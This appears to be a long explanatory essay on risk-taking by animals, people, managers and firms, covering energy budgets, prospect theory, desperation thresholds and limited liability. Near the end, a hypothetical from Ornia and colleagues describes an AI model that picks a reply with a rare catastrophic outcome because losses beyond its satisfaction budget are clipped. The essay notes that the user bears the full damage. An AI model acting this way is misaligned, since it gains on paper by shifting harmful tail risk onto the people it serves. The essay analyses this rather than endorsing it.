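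Some researchers have tried to predict risk preferences from a species' natural habitat instead of an animal's current energy budget, but they have drawn opposite conclusions from the same premise. One team argued that chimpanzees should be more risk-prone than bonobos because their food in the wild is less certain. Another argued that lemurs should be risk-averse because Madagascar is unpredictable. Both teams observed what they expected, and some of the lemurs kept choosing the constant option even when the variable one gave twice as much on average. Houston and Rosenström find neither argument convincing, since a species in an unpredictable place might instead evolve ways to cope, such as hoarding food.

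### The pea plants

In 2016, Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh found apparent support for the rule in pea plants. They divided each plant's roots between two pots, one with a constant nutrient level and the other with a level that varied over time around the same average. When the average was low, the plants grew more roots in the variable pot, and when it was high, they grew more in the constant one. The researchers had also measured how well peas did at different constant nutrient levels and found an S-shaped curve, which bends upward at low levels and downward at high ones. By Jensen's inequality, variance should help a plant on the lower part of the curve and harm it on the upper part.

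Houston and Rosenström accept that the pea plants responded to variability but not that the response was optimal. In the energy-budget rule, only the total counts, so 50 seeds in the morning and 20 in the afternoon are as good as the reverse. But a plant that gets rich soil first and poor soil later will grow differently from one that gets them in the opposite order, because early growth affects what it can absorb afterwards. A curve measured under constant conditions therefore can't show how well a plant will do when conditions vary. To establish that the peas placed their roots well, someone would need to show that those with more roots in the variable pot did better when nutrients were scarce.

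### How many studies found the switch

Kacelnik and Bateson published the first large review in 1996. It covered 59 studies of 28 species, including insects, fish, birds and mammals, and most of the studies found some sensitivity to variance. Animals were usually risk-averse or indifferent when the amount of food varied, and almost always risk-prone when the delay before food varied. Most of these studies did not test the energy-budget rule, because they did not manipulate the animals' energy budgets. According to Bautista and colleagues, only 19 of the studies on amounts and six of those on delays did so, and none of the six showed a convincing switch in risk preference.

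In 2013, Kacelnik and El Mouden examined 35 studies that had manipulated energy budgets while the amount of food varied. They found the predicted switch in only ten and judged the experimental support to be weak.

Ten of 35 studies finding the predicted effect is still more than we would expect by chance. If budgets had no effect and each study had a 2.5% chance of a false positive in the predicted direction, we would expect about one false positive. Unpublished failures could account for part of the gap. The results suggest that budgets alter risk preferences in some animals under some conditions, but that using the rule to predict a new experiment's result would usually give the wrong answer.

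Defenders of the rule have two replies. The first is that many tests used unsuitable animals. In the 1996 review, failures tended to involve larger species, for which a single bad day is rarely fatal. This may be true, but Bautista and colleagues mention a 1990 test that found no effect of budget on choices between amounts in black-capped chickadees, which are about as small as coal tits.

The other reply, from Lim and colleagues, is a gradual version of the rule that predicts strong preferences only close to the requirement. On this view, an experiment in which well-fed birds gamble or very hungry ones play safe counts against the rule only if the choice would have made a real difference to survival.

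This makes sense biologically, but it also makes the rule much harder to refute, since few experimenters know how far their animals are from the requirement. It also fits the early successes poorly. Caraco's dark-eyed juncos showed their strongest preferences at 270 and 900 seeds, but the gradual rule predicts weak preferences that far from the 602 they needed. Studies that place the same animals at several distances from the requirement provide better evidence for the gradual rule. Lim and colleagues cite Hurly's hummingbirds, which became more risk-averse as their expected reserves fell towards the survival level from above. They also cite starlings that had enough food and became more risk-averse in colder conditions, which raised their requirement and so brought it closer to what they could expect to have. If hardship always encouraged gambling, the starlings would have become less risk-averse.

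*A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings* (2018) cites the weak support for the energy-budget rule as a reason to look for other explanations of why individuals differ in risk preference. It investigates the birds' biological age instead.

### Explanations from memory, timing and learning

If budgets don't explain most risk preferences in animals, the way animals perceive and remember food might. The best-developed account of this kind is *scalar utility theory*. It starts from Weber's law, the principle that the smallest difference we can detect between two quantities grows in proportion to their size. According to the theory, an animal remembers each amount of food or length of delay with an error proportional to the real value. To choose between two options, it recalls one memory of each and takes the option that seems better.

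*Preferences for Fixed and Variable Food Sources* (Bateson and Kacelnik, 1995) tested the idea with six starlings. The fixed option always gave five units of food after 20 seconds. In one treatment, the alternative gave three or seven units after the same delay. In the other, it gave five units after either 2.5 or 60.5 seconds. The birds weakly avoided the variable amounts and strongly preferred the variable delays. The variable delays averaged 31.5 seconds, so a bird that always chose them got about 15% less food per minute than from the fixed option, counting the pauses between trials.

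Suppose the memory error is 30%, which Lim and colleagues give as the measured figure for starlings. A remembered seven is spread more widely than a remembered three, so it falls below a remembered five about 22% of the time, while a remembered three exceeds a remembered five only about 13% of the time. The theory therefore predicts that the bird should choose the fixed amount in about 55% of trials, which agrees well with a weak aversion to variable amounts. For delays, the same calculation also gets the direction of the preference right, but it predicts that the bird should choose the variable option in only about 51% of trials, far too few for a strong preference. Houston and Rosenström make the same objection.

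A simpler idea explains the delays better. Suppose an animal divides the food it gets on each visit by the time it waits, ignores the pause before the next visit, and then averages these rates. Biologists call this the *short-term rate*. Five units after 2.5 seconds is a rate of 2 per second, and five units after 60.5 seconds is 0.08, so the average is 1.04. The fixed option's rate is only 0.25, about a quarter of that. For the coal tits, the same reasoning predicts indifference at a fixed delay of 6.1 seconds. The cold birds were indifferent at 8.5 seconds, which is fairly close, although the difference was statistically significant.

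The short-term rate of food intake can also explain some aversion to variable amounts of food. A larger meal usually takes longer to eat, so it raises the intake rate for that visit by less than a smaller meal lowers it. If an experimenter varies only the concentration of a sugar solution, drinking time barely changes, so the aversion should disappear.

These accounts and the energy-budget rule make different predictions about several of the results.

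| Result | Energy-budget rule | Scalar utility theory | Short-term rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juncos switch when their budget changes | Predicted | Not predicted | Not predicted |
| Starlings prefer variable delays on a positive budget | Not predicted | Predicted, but too weakly | Predicted |
| Starlings prefer variable delays in a known order | Not predicted | Predicted | Predicted |
| Animals prefer an even chance of a large or small amount | Only when they face a shortfall | Not predicted | Not predicted |

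The last row is a particular problem for scalar utility theory, which always predicts risk aversion when the options have equal means and the two amounts are equally likely. Houston and Rosenström list 17 findings of risk seeking in such choices, from pigeons, rats, Siberian jays, monkeys, gorillas, orangutans and people. Lim and colleagues add that the theory does no better than the energy-budget rule on the 35 studies in the 2013 review. Only 8 of those studies found consistent risk aversion, while 11 found some and 16 found none.

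They also object to versions of the theory in which the animal compares the most common remembered value of each option. Such an animal would choose five units for certain over an even chance of four or eight, giving up a sixth of its food on average. Natural selection should work against that habit unless it brings some other benefit, such as much simpler computation.

Learning could produce risk preferences without any error of memory. For example, an animal might judge each feeder only by its last visit there. If one feeder always gives three seeds and the other gives none or six, the animal returns to the second feeder until it finds it empty. It then switches to the steady feeder and never goes back, because it remembers the other feeder as giving nothing. It looks risk-averse although it has no attitude to risk. Researchers call this the *hot stove effect*, after a cat that once sat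 on a hot stove and now avoids cold ones too. The effect is probably more important in the wild than in the experiments on juncos and starlings, where forced trials made the birds keep sampling both options.

More realistic learning rules take several past visits into account but give the most weight to the latest, and they can produce either risk aversion or risk seeking. Houston and Rosenström describe a feeder that gives nothing or two units equally often. If all the empty visits come first, the animal will value the feeder at nearly two, and if they come last, at nearly zero. They use this example to criticise a popular argument for risk aversion. According to that argument, each extra unit of food strengthens a preference by less than the one before, so by Jensen's inequality variable amounts must be less attractive. That follows only if the animal averages the effects of all its past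 rewards equally, which a learning animal may not do.

The order of an animal's choices may therefore distinguish between the theories better than its overall preference does. Under the energy-budget rule, a bird that gambles because it is behind has no reason to stop after a loss, which leaves it further behind. It might stop after a win, since it may then have enough. After a win, however, rats usually choose the variable option again. Monkeys also repeat it after a good outcome and tend to leave it after a bad one, as an animal learning from recent rewards would. In Caraco's experiments, by contrast, a junco's choice did not detectably depend on its previous one. Most later studies report only averages over many choices and animals, which hide the order of choices.

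## People who are behind: reference points and requirements

A person who has fallen behind, like a bird short of food at dusk, may gamble because only a lucky win would be enough. But some people gamble when even a win would leave them short, or when nothing practical depends on catching up. *Prospect theory*, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, offers an explanation based on how people perceive losses.

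According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a *reference point*, which is usually what they have now but can also be what they had earlier or expected to have. Each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before, so by Jensen's inequality people should avoid risk when choosing between gains and seek it when choosing between losses. Losses also count for more than gains of the same size, which is called *loss aversion*. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman found that people accepted an even chance of winning or losing money only if the possible win was at least twice the possible loss.

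One of the original 1979 questions offered a guaranteed 3,000 or an 80% chance of 4,000. Most people took the guaranteed sum, although the gamble is worth 3,200 on average. When both amounts were losses, most people gambled, although the gamble then loses more on average. IPS News' *The science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020) describes how Kai Ruggeri and an international team put the questions to more than 4,000 people in 19 countries, after a paper had questioned the evidence for loss aversion. They found largely the same patterns, though often weaker.

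### A gamble that cannot reach the target

Suppose a woman is $50 short of what she needs tonight and can make one last bet, with an even chance of winning or losing $20. If she cares only about reaching the target, she has no reason to take the bet, because she will fall short whether she wins or loses. If she has any other use for the money, a small house edge is enough reason to refuse.

Now suppose she experiences her position as a loss of $50, and the pain of a loss grows with its square root. If she doesn't bet, her pain is √50, or about 7.07. If she bets, she ends up either $30 or $70 behind, and her average pain is (5.48 + 8.37)/2, or about 6.92. So she should bet, even if losing would cost her $22 instead of $20.

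The two theories also disagree about a man who has won $30 this evening and needs $50. Winning the same bet would take him exactly to his target, so he should accept it if only the target matters. But if he measures his gains from where he started, and his pleasure grows with their square root, he should keep his $30, which is worth 5.48 to him, because the gamble is worth only 5.12 on average.

These predictions depend on the reference point. If the woman has got used to being $50 short, she may treat the bet as an ordinary chance to win or lose $20, and loss aversion would then make her refuse. Prospect theory doesn't specify when people adjust their reference points, so almost any single choice can be made to fit it. To test the theory with a choice, an experimenter has to establish the reference point independently of that choice.

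### Why a survival requirement is not a reference point

In 2008, McDermott, Fowler and Smirnov proposed that the two theories have a common origin. They treated the energy an animal needs to survive the night as the reference point, so an expected shortfall counts as a loss and an expected surplus as a gain. If they are right, the energy-budget rule could explain the preferences that prospect theory describes.

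Houston, Fawcett and colleagues (2014), in *Clarifying the relationship between prospect theory and risk-sensitive foraging theory*, reject equating a reference point with a survival requirement, because a reference point typically moves with a person's circumstances while a requirement stays fixed. In an example they borrow from Kahneman, one person learns that her wealth has fallen from 4 million to 3 million, and another learns that his has risen from 1 million to 1.1 million. He will typically be happier, though she is far richer. A theory about reaching a fixed level can't explain this, because only final wealth matters in such a theory.

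Loss aversion doesn't follow from a survival requirement either. In the z-score model, gains close to the requirement matter more than losses. The bird from earlier needs 100 units and can choose between foods with standard deviations of 5 and 20. If it expects exactly 100, it survives half the time. With five more units, it should choose the steady food, and its chance of survival rises 34 percentage points to 84%. With five fewer, it should gamble on the variable food, which limits the fall to 10 points and leaves it with a 40% chance.

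Houston and colleagues also object that the curve relating energy to future offspring takes many shapes, depending on the animal's situation, and few resemble the curve in prospect theory. They don't rule out an evolutionary explanation of prospect theory. In *Risk Attitudes in a Changing Environment*, Mallpress, Fawcett and colleagues propose an evolutionary explanation for a related pattern, in which people avoid risk when gains are likely but seek it when losses are likely.

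### The wish to break even

The best-known experiments on people who have just lost money are in Thaler and Johnson's *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even* (1990). Thaler's 1999 review *Mental Accounting Matters* gives the results for three of their problems.

| Position | Gamble | Alternative | Share who gambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just won $30 | Even chance of winning or losing $9 | No further gain or loss | 70% |
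| Just lost $30 | Even chance of winning or losing $9 | No further gain or loss | 40% |
| Just lost $30 | One-in-three chance of winning $30 | $10 for certain | 60% |

The middle row resembles the case of the woman who is $50 short. A person who still feels $30 behind would end up $21 or $39 behind after the bet, so prospect theory predicts that they will gamble. Most people refused the bet. Thaler and Johnson conclude that people do not automatically combine an earlier loss with the next bet. A further loss may even hurt more than usual soon after the first.

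Most people gambled in the last row, where a win would cancel the loss completely. This is called the *break-even effect*. The comparison is imperfect because the gamble in the last row also carries no danger of losing more. But *When risk seeking becomes a motivational necessity* (2010) reports a similar pattern in four studies. People who had lost money and were concerned mainly with security sought risk when only the risky option could eliminate the loss.

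So people seem to treat breaking even as a requirement, although they would not starve or go bankrupt if they finished a few dollars short. Their history sets this target, as in prospect theory, but their gambling depends on whether they can reach it, as in the requirement models.

The first row fits neither theory easily. *Effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking* explains Thaler and Johnson's interpretation that people who are ahead think of their winnings as the casino's money and, until it is gone, see a loss as a smaller gain. An observer therefore can't infer that someone is behind just because they raise the stakes.

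### Experiments that give people a requirement

Researchers can impose a requirement directly in the laboratory by paying people only if they reach a certain score. Mishra and Lalumière (2010), in *You can't always get what you want*, did this in several tasks in which people chose between a safe and a risky option and needed a minimum amount to succeed. Participants shifted towards the risky option as the safe one became less likely to provide enough.

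Kolling, Wittmann and Rushworth (2014), in *Multiple Neural Mechanisms of Decision Making and Their Competition*, measured how people respond as their position changes. They gave 18 people 24 blocks of eight choices, each between a likely small win and a less likely large one. The same eight choices appeared in every block in a different order. Anyone who finished a block below its target lost all the points from that block. High targets carried a bonus for success, so every block was worth about the same at the start.

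The researchers define *risk pressure* as the number of points a person still needs, divided by the number of choices left. Someone who needs 600 points in total, has 200 and has four choices left is under a risk pressure of 100 points per choice. If a win on the safer options adds only 80 points, even four wins in a row would not get them to 600.

The safer option had the higher average payoff in six of the eight choices, and people generally preferred it. But they chose the riskier option more often as risk pressure rose, even after the researchers controlled for how attractive the two options were. The average effect across participants was about 1.6 times its standard deviation, which suggests that nearly everyone shifted in the same direction. This ratio doesn't measure how many extra gambles the pressure caused. People were still somewhat more cautious than a nearly optimal strategy.

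Timing could explain part of the shift. In *Motivated to Gain*, Xing, Meng and colleagues (2019) describe an *ending effect*, in which people take more risks in the last round of a series. In Kolling's task, a person who is behind comes under more pressure as the block runs out, so the effect of pressure can look like an ending effect. But an ending effect alone would also make people take more risks in the last round when they have already reached their target and are under no pressure.

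Neither experiment rules out reference points, since participants might adopt the target as theirs. *Framing* experiments help because they change whether people see an outcome as a gain or a loss without changing the outcome itself. *Need, frames, and time constraints in risky decision-making* combined gain and loss descriptions with three minimum scores. People took more risks when the options were described as losses, and also when the minimum score was highest. If they had cared only about reaching the minimum, the description would have made no difference.

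*Beyond gains and losses* (2012) argues for a closer connection between reference points and requirements, in which a description can change people's behaviour by changing what they think they must achieve. It reports five experiments on the "Asian disease problem", in which people can save 200 of 600 patients for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving them all. More people gamble when the certain option is described as 400 patients dying. The proposed explanation is that the mention of deaths makes people feel that saving 200 isn't enough, so the gamble becomes the only way to save as many as they feel they need to.

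Requirements also affect how people treat each other. *Desperation and inequality increase stealing* describes four experiments in which about 1,000 British and American adults played a game where they could cooperate or steal. Players stole more when they were below a critical level of resources, even when stealing lost them money on average. Harsher penalties still deterred desperate players somewhat, although the researchers had expected these players to ignore the severity of the punishment because they had little left to lose.

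### The desperation threshold

Outside the laboratory, the closest equivalent to an announced target may be the income a household needs for food, rent and heating. The political scientist James Scott described such a level among farmers in Asia. *Why is violence high and persistent in deprived communities?* quotes him as saying that below it, the loss of "subsistence, security and status is massive and painful". Scott thought it might be better described as a "danger zone" than as a level.

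Social scientists have long disagreed about whether poverty makes people cautious, because they can't afford a loss, or reckless, because they have little to lose. The *desperation threshold* model in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking* (de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle, 2025) predicts that people just above the threshold will avoid risk and people below it will seek risk.

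In the model, a person whose resources are x above the threshold (x is negative below it) has a utility of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), plus x/50 if x is positive. The first term is an S-shaped curve that rises steeply around the threshold, and the second gives people above the threshold some benefit from being richer. Suppose someone can choose between a guaranteed sum and an even chance of €800, which is worth €400 on average. If x is in hundreds of euros, the smallest guaranteed sum the person should accept is as follows:

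| Resources | Smallest acceptable guaranteed sum |
|---|---|
| €1,500 below the threshold | €731 |
| €800 below | €690 |
| €400 below | €415 |
| At the threshold | €140 |
| €500 above | €384 |

A person €800 below the threshold should turn down a guaranteed €600 and gamble, because the €600 would still leave them below it. A person at the threshold should accept as little as €140 rather than gamble, because they need only a little more to be secure. The switch from caution to gambling comes about €400 below the threshold, because the gamble can't lose money and a guaranteed €400 would bring a person at that point exactly up to the threshold.

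The first row differs from what a pure requirement would give. Someone €1,500 short can't reach the threshold with €800, yet the formula still ranks the gamble above a guaranteed €700, as prospect theory might. This happens because the formula replaces an abrupt step with a smooth curve. But the difference in utility is only about 0.0001, compared with roughly 1 for getting well above the threshold, so almost any other consideration could outweigh it.

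de Courson and colleagues tested the model on 232 French and 240 British adults, who answered monthly surveys for a year from September 2022. Each month, the participants said whether they would prefer an even chance of €800 or a guaranteed sum, which rose from €100 to €700 in seven steps. The choices were hypothetical. On average, people chose the gamble 2.3 times out of seven, which is cautious.

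The researchers measured resources in two ways. The objective measure compared household income with unavoidable costs such as rent and energy. The subjective measure combined people's own estimates of their risk of becoming destitute, losing a suitable home and losing suitable work. Below, "strong risk-takers" are people who chose the gamble more than four times, meaning they preferred it to a guaranteed €500 or more.

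| Group | Never gambled | Strong risk-takers | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.4% | 6% | 4,882 |
| Lowest 5% on the objective measure | 34.7% | 8.4% | 242 |
| Lowest 5% on the subjective measure | 23.7% | 12% | 243 |

Extreme caution was more common in both of the poorest groups. Extreme risk-taking was clearly more common only among those who felt poorest. Two connected straight lines fitted to the subjective measure formed the predicted V-shape, with risk-taking first falling and then rising as resources declined. Only 3.9% of the answers were below the turning point. A smooth curve did not fit significantly better than a single straight line, and the objective measure gave no reliable evidence of a V-shape.

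The evidence for the rise in risk-taking comes from few answers. Twelve per cent of 243 is about 29, compared with about 15 expected at the rate for the whole sample. Some of the 29 probably came from the same people in different months. The subjective measure also covers the danger of future losses, so someone with a high score could be just above the threshold instead of below it. An anxious person might both overestimate the danger and answer the gambling questions unusually.

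The evidence that poor people differ more from each other in risk-taking is stronger. Answers from people who found it "very difficult" to manage financially had 35% more variance than other people's. People with fewer resources did not give more inconsistent answers, so misunderstanding the questions doesn't seem to explain the difference. Extreme attitudes to risk could instead cause poverty, since reckless people may lose their money and very cautious people may miss good opportunities. But individuals' answers were only moderately stable over the year, so a fixed taste for risk can't fully explain the pattern. When a participant's objective resources fell, their risk-taking usually fell too, as the model predicts for the majority who stay above the threshold.

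Other field studies also have mixed results. Most studies in rich countries find that poorer people take fewer risks. However, one survey of Americans over 50 found that the poorest and richest fifths were the most willing to take risks. In another analysis of the same survey, people who depended heavily on social security were more willing to take risks shortly before their payments arrived. This is better evidence that circumstances matter, because it compares similar people at different points in the payment cycle. In three of four groups of herders, the poorest households kept mostly small livestock, which are more productive than camels but more vulnerable to drought.

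### Managers who miss their targets

A manager may have a target and a survival level at the same time. In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), James March and Zur Shapira examined how executives think about risk. Many executives associated risk with the size of a possible loss and gave little thought to variance. They considered risks more justified when a firm was missing its targets, but not if failure could threaten the firm's survival.

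March and Shapira turned this into a formal model in 1992. In their model, managers who focus on a target they have missed take more risk the further they are below it, while those who focus on survival take less risk the closer they are to failure. So if a firm's resources keep shrinking, its managers may become bolder and then suddenly cautious when their attention shifts to survival. The poorer of the two *MemeEconomy* agents would be in this position, since it is far below its target and just above elimination.

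The model can explain why two managers in the same position behave differently, which a model based only on resources cannot. But unless researchers measure attention separately, they can explain any result afterwards by saying that the manager was thinking about the other level.

Mutual funds provide a field test, because investors put much of their new money into the funds with the best results for the calendar year. A manager who is behind in June can catch up by taking more risk. In *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (1996), Brown, Harlow and Starks studied 334 growth funds from 1976 to 1991. They found that funds with poor results by midyear increased their volatility more later in the year than funds with good results did.

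In 2001, Jeffrey Busse tested this finding using daily returns for 230 funds and found no such increase in volatility among the losing funds. Brown and colleagues had estimated volatility from monthly returns, which give only a handful of observations for each part of a year. Busse attributed their result to a bias in the monthly estimates.

Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2009) found that fund managers who were behind at mid-year took more risk than those ahead when markets were rising and dismissal was unlikely, but less risk than those ahead when markets were falling and dismissal was more likely. This fits March and Shapira's distinction between missing a target and failing to survive. The finding is weaker evidence about how people gamble with their own last dollars, because most of the money a fund manager puts at risk belongs to investors.

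## Losses the agent does not bear

A fund manager whose bets go badly may lose a bonus or a job but doesn't have to repay the investors. So the manager can profit on average from a gamble that loses money on average, even with no target to meet. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Outside options and risk attitude*, quote Adam Smith's 1776 remark that limiting shareholders' losses "encourages many people to become adventurers in joint stock companies". Smith thought these people would never risk their fortunes in a private partnership, where each partner was liable for all the debts.

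### A payoff with a flat bottom

Suppose an agent with a budget of b takes a gamble whose outcome is R, which is positive for a gain and negative for a loss. Under limited liability, the agent receives

max(−b, R),

meaning R or −b, whichever is larger. An agent that has $5 and loses $10 pays $5, and someone else bears the other $5.

On a graph against R, this payoff is flat up to −b and then rises dollar for dollar. It is therefore convex, and by Jensen's inequality a mean-preserving spread can't lower the agent's average payoff. It raises the average if it adds to the losses beyond b. The extra money comes from other people, as we can see by splitting the average into two parts:

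average of max(−b, R) = average of R + average loss beyond b.

The agent will accept a gamble with a lower mean whenever the extra loss it passes on to others exceeds the drop in the mean. Here the agent has no requirement to meet and values every dollar equally.

In one round of the coin game, the agent chooses between $1 for certain and a coin flip that wins or loses $10. If its budget is b dollars, with b no more than 10, it can lose only b, so its average payoff from the coin is (10 − b)/2. This is more than $1 when the budget is below $8.

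| Budget | Agent's average payoff from the coin | Average loss passed on to others | Better choice for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $4 | $4 | Coin |
| $5 | $2.50 | $2.50 | Coin |
| $8 | $1 | $1 | Neither |
| $10 or more | $0 | $0 | $1 for certain |

The coin flip's true mean payoff is zero, so whatever the agent gains on average, others lose. Choosing the coin over the certain dollar leaves an agent with $5 better off by $1.50 on average and others worse off by $2.50.

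The $8 threshold depends on the size of the bet. If the coin flip were for $1,000 instead, an agent with $900 would choose the flip over the certain dollar. So an agent can have a lot of money and still be close to its limit if the available gambles are large enough.

More variance doesn't always make a gamble more attractive to such an agent. The hidden bet wins $1 with probability 99% and loses $99 with probability 1%. It has slightly less variance than the $10 coin toss, and both have a mean of zero. An agent with $5 prefers the coin toss, which is worth $2.50 to it on average, compared with $0.94 for the hidden bet. But an agent with $20 can cover any loss from the coin toss, so the toss is worth nothing to it on average, while the hidden bet is still worth $0.79. An agent with limited liability can thus have a reason to take tail risks even when it has none to take ordinary ones.

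Bliss (2000) makes the same point about financial options in *The Pitfalls in Inferring Risk from Financial Market Data*. In his example, two assets have the same average payoff but different variances, and the option's terms determine which asset makes it more valuable. Risk raises an option's value if the riskier asset is a mean-preserving spread of the other, or if both assets follow, say, a lognormal distribution, but higher variance alone does not guarantee a higher value.

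### Shareholders and deposit insurers

A *call option* is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price. Shareholders in a firm with debt hold something very similar. Suppose the firm owes D and its assets are worth V when the debt is due. If V exceeds D, the shareholders can repay the debt and keep the difference. If not, they can walk away. They therefore receive max(V − D, 0), the same payoff as a call option to buy the firm's assets for D. *On the pricing of corporate debt* (Merton, 1973) and *Agency costs and the theory of the firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) both use this equivalence. This is the clipped payoff again, with b as the shareholders' own stake in the firm and R as the change in the value of its assets.

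The lenders bear the losses that the shareholders avoid. Merton describes a risky loan as a safe loan combined with a guarantee that the lender gives the borrower (interview in Mitchell 2004, *Model Mind*). This guarantee resembles a *put option*, the right to sell something at a fixed price. When a government insures bank deposits, it takes over the guarantee from the depositors and pays max(D − V, 0), where D is now the value of the deposits. A failing bank in effect sells its assets to the insurer for the value of its deposits (Krainer 1998, *The 1997 Nobel Prize in Economics*). *An Analytic Derivation of the Cost of Deposit Insurance and Loan Guarantees* (Merton 1977) uses option pricing to calculate the cost of this insurance.

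Suppose a bank has assets of $100 million and insured deposits of $95 million, so its shareholders have a stake of $5 million. It can choose between three sets of loans. Each risky set has two equally likely outcomes. All figures ignore interest and are in millions of dollars.

| Loans | Final assets | Average final assets | Shareholders' average payoff | Insurer's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
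| Steady | 100 | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| Risky | 80 or 120 | 100 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| Risky and loss-making | 80 or 110 | 95 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The shareholders do better with either risky set than with the steady loans, although the last set loses $5 million on average.

These averages assume that everyone is neutral about risk, but options can be priced without that assumption. Krainer's example is a $20 stock that will be worth either $25 or $15 after one period, and a put option to sell it for $18. An investor who buys three shares and ten puts will have $75 either way. At an interest rate of 5%, a guaranteed $75 is worth $71.43 today. The shares cost $60, so the ten puts must cost $11.43, or $1.14 each, whatever investors think about risk. If the stock could instead rise to $30 or fall to $10, the same reasoning gives a put price of $3.43. An insurer that charges both kinds of bank the same premium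 therefore subsidizes the riskier one. Bliss wrote in 2000 that American deposit insurance premiums hardly varied with risk.

Ordinary lenders can protect themselves by charging more. Jensen and Meckling describe an owner who promises a steady project, sells bonds to pay for it, and then switches to a riskier one. The switch lowers the value of the bonds and can make the owner richer even if it also lowers the value of the whole firm. Jensen and Meckling compare this to playing poker with borrowed money, with liability limited to a small stake. But lenders who expect the switch will pay less for the bonds.

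In the bank example, suppose the $95 million is owed to uninsured lenders. If they expect the bank to make the loss-making loans, they will pay only $87.5 million for the promise of $95 million. The lenders then lose nothing on average, and the shareholders bear the whole $5 million loss. The shareholders would be better off if they could credibly promise to make the steady loans. Limited liability harms other people only if they fail to foresee the risk, can't charge for it, or don't charge for it, as with a deposit insurer that charges a flat premium.

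### An assistant with an impatient user

Jarne Ornia and colleagues apply clipping to an imaginary AI assistant. Its budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction, and the user ends the conversation if the budget falls to zero. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extremely detailed one. With one reply left and a budget of 10, it has the following options.

| Reply | Possible changes in satisfaction | True average | Average after clipping |
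|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of 10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Extremely detailed answer | 95% chance of 10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best without clipping, but clipping limits the assistant's loss to 10 in both bad outcomes, so the assistant prefers the extremely detailed answer, which goes wrong half as often. It would make the same choice if the worst outcome were −1,000.

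With one reply left, the assistant prefers the extremely detailed answer at any budget below 50, not just near zero. That answer's advantage is greatest at a budget of 20, where the assistant bears the full loss from a bad moderate answer but only a fifth of the loss from a disastrous detailed one. At a budget of 1, it bears almost none of either loss, so it has less reason to prefer one answer to the other.

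The part of a −100 loss that exceeds the budget may not matter if the number represents annoyance that ends with the conversation. But if it represents a damaging mistake that the user acts on, the user bears the whole loss, including the part the assistant no longer counts.

### What an agent's choices reveal about its attitude to risk

Limited liability is what Curello and colleagues call an *outside option*, a fallback that an agent can choose after learning how a gamble turned out. For example, a failed entrepreneur can declare bankruptcy, and someone who dislikes a new occupation can retrain. Their main theorem is that having an outside option always makes an agent's behaviour less risk-averse, and that any fall in risk-aversion could have come from an outside option.

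In symbols, let v(x) be the value that the agent truly places on an outcome x, and let k be the value of the fallback. The fallback may be uncertain or unavailable, and F(k) is the probability that it is worth k or less. The agent takes whichever is better, so it gets max{v(x), k}. Someone who sees only its choices between gambles will attribute to it a utility function u such that

αu(x) + β = ∫ max{v(x), k} F(dk) for every x.

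The right-hand side is the average over all possible fallbacks, while α > 0 and β only change the scale of u. By the theorem, u is less risk-averse than v if and only if some F satisfies this equation. "Less risk-averse" here means that whenever an agent with utility v would choose a gamble over a sure outcome, an agent with utility u would too, and the agent with utility u may also accept gambles that the other would refuse.

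The agent keeps an outcome x, instead of using the fallback, with probability F(v(x)). A slightly better outcome benefits the agent only in that case, so this probability is the slope of u plotted against v. The probability rises as the outcome improves, which makes the curve convex. Conversely, any less risk-averse utility function is convex when plotted against v, and we can rescale its rising slope to serve as F.

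An agent's choices therefore put a lower bound on its true risk-aversion but no upper bound. Curello and colleagues illustrate this with a family of utility functions in which one number measures risk-aversion, and a fallback of strength λ reduces that number by λ. If an agent's choices give a value of −1, which is risk-seeking, its true value could be −1 with no fallback, or 5 with a fallback of strength 6. If a fallback is the only distortion, an agent that acts cautiously must be at least as cautious as it appears.

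An observer can learn almost nothing about the fallback from even a complete record of the agent's choices between gambles, and so has to find out about it some other way.

The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that its fallback is statistically independent of the gamble. Without independence, a fallback can make an agent more cautious. Suppose a risk-neutral investor can take $4 for certain or bet on a gold mine, which has a 50% chance of finding gold and paying $9 and otherwise pays nothing. She prefers the bet, which is worth $4.50 on average. Now suppose that if the mine finds gold, she can exchange her payoff for a job worth $6. The bet is still worth $4.50, because she would rather keep the $9 than take the job. But the safe option is now worth $5 on average, because she can exchange her $4 for the job half the time, so she chooses it over the bet.

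The theorem also requires that every outcome, except possibly the very worst, has some chance of being at least as good as the fallback. A fixed budget can break this condition, because an agent with only $5 doesn't care whether it loses $20 or $100, although it would if it had to pay in full. Even then, the fallback can't make the agent strictly prefer a sure outcome to a gamble it would otherwise have taken, but it can make the agent indifferent between them. A small chance of having to pay in full would restore the condition.

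Finally, the theorem covers only a single choice. An agent that expects further rounds has to consider what it would forfeit by going bankrupt now, which can make it cautious.

### How limited liability differs from a requirement

An agent with a requirement and an agent with limited liability may both choose the $10 coin over a guaranteed $1, but for different reasons. Suppose the first cares only about reaching its requirement tonight and must pay all its own losses, while the second has no requirement but can't lose more than its budget.

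| Budget | Requirement, if any | Choice of the agent with a requirement | Choice of the agent with limited liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $6 | $1 for certain | Coin |
| $5 | $15 | Coin | Coin |
| $15 | $16 | $1 for certain | $1 for certain |
| $15 | $25 | Coin | $1 for certain |

The agent with a requirement takes the coin flip, despite its lower mean, only when the certain dollar would leave it short and winning the flip could be enough. The gamble lowers its own average holding. The agent with limited liability takes the flip when it can pass enough of the loss on to other people, and on average it gains at their expense. If both agents had to pay their losses in full, only the one with limited liability would stop gambling.

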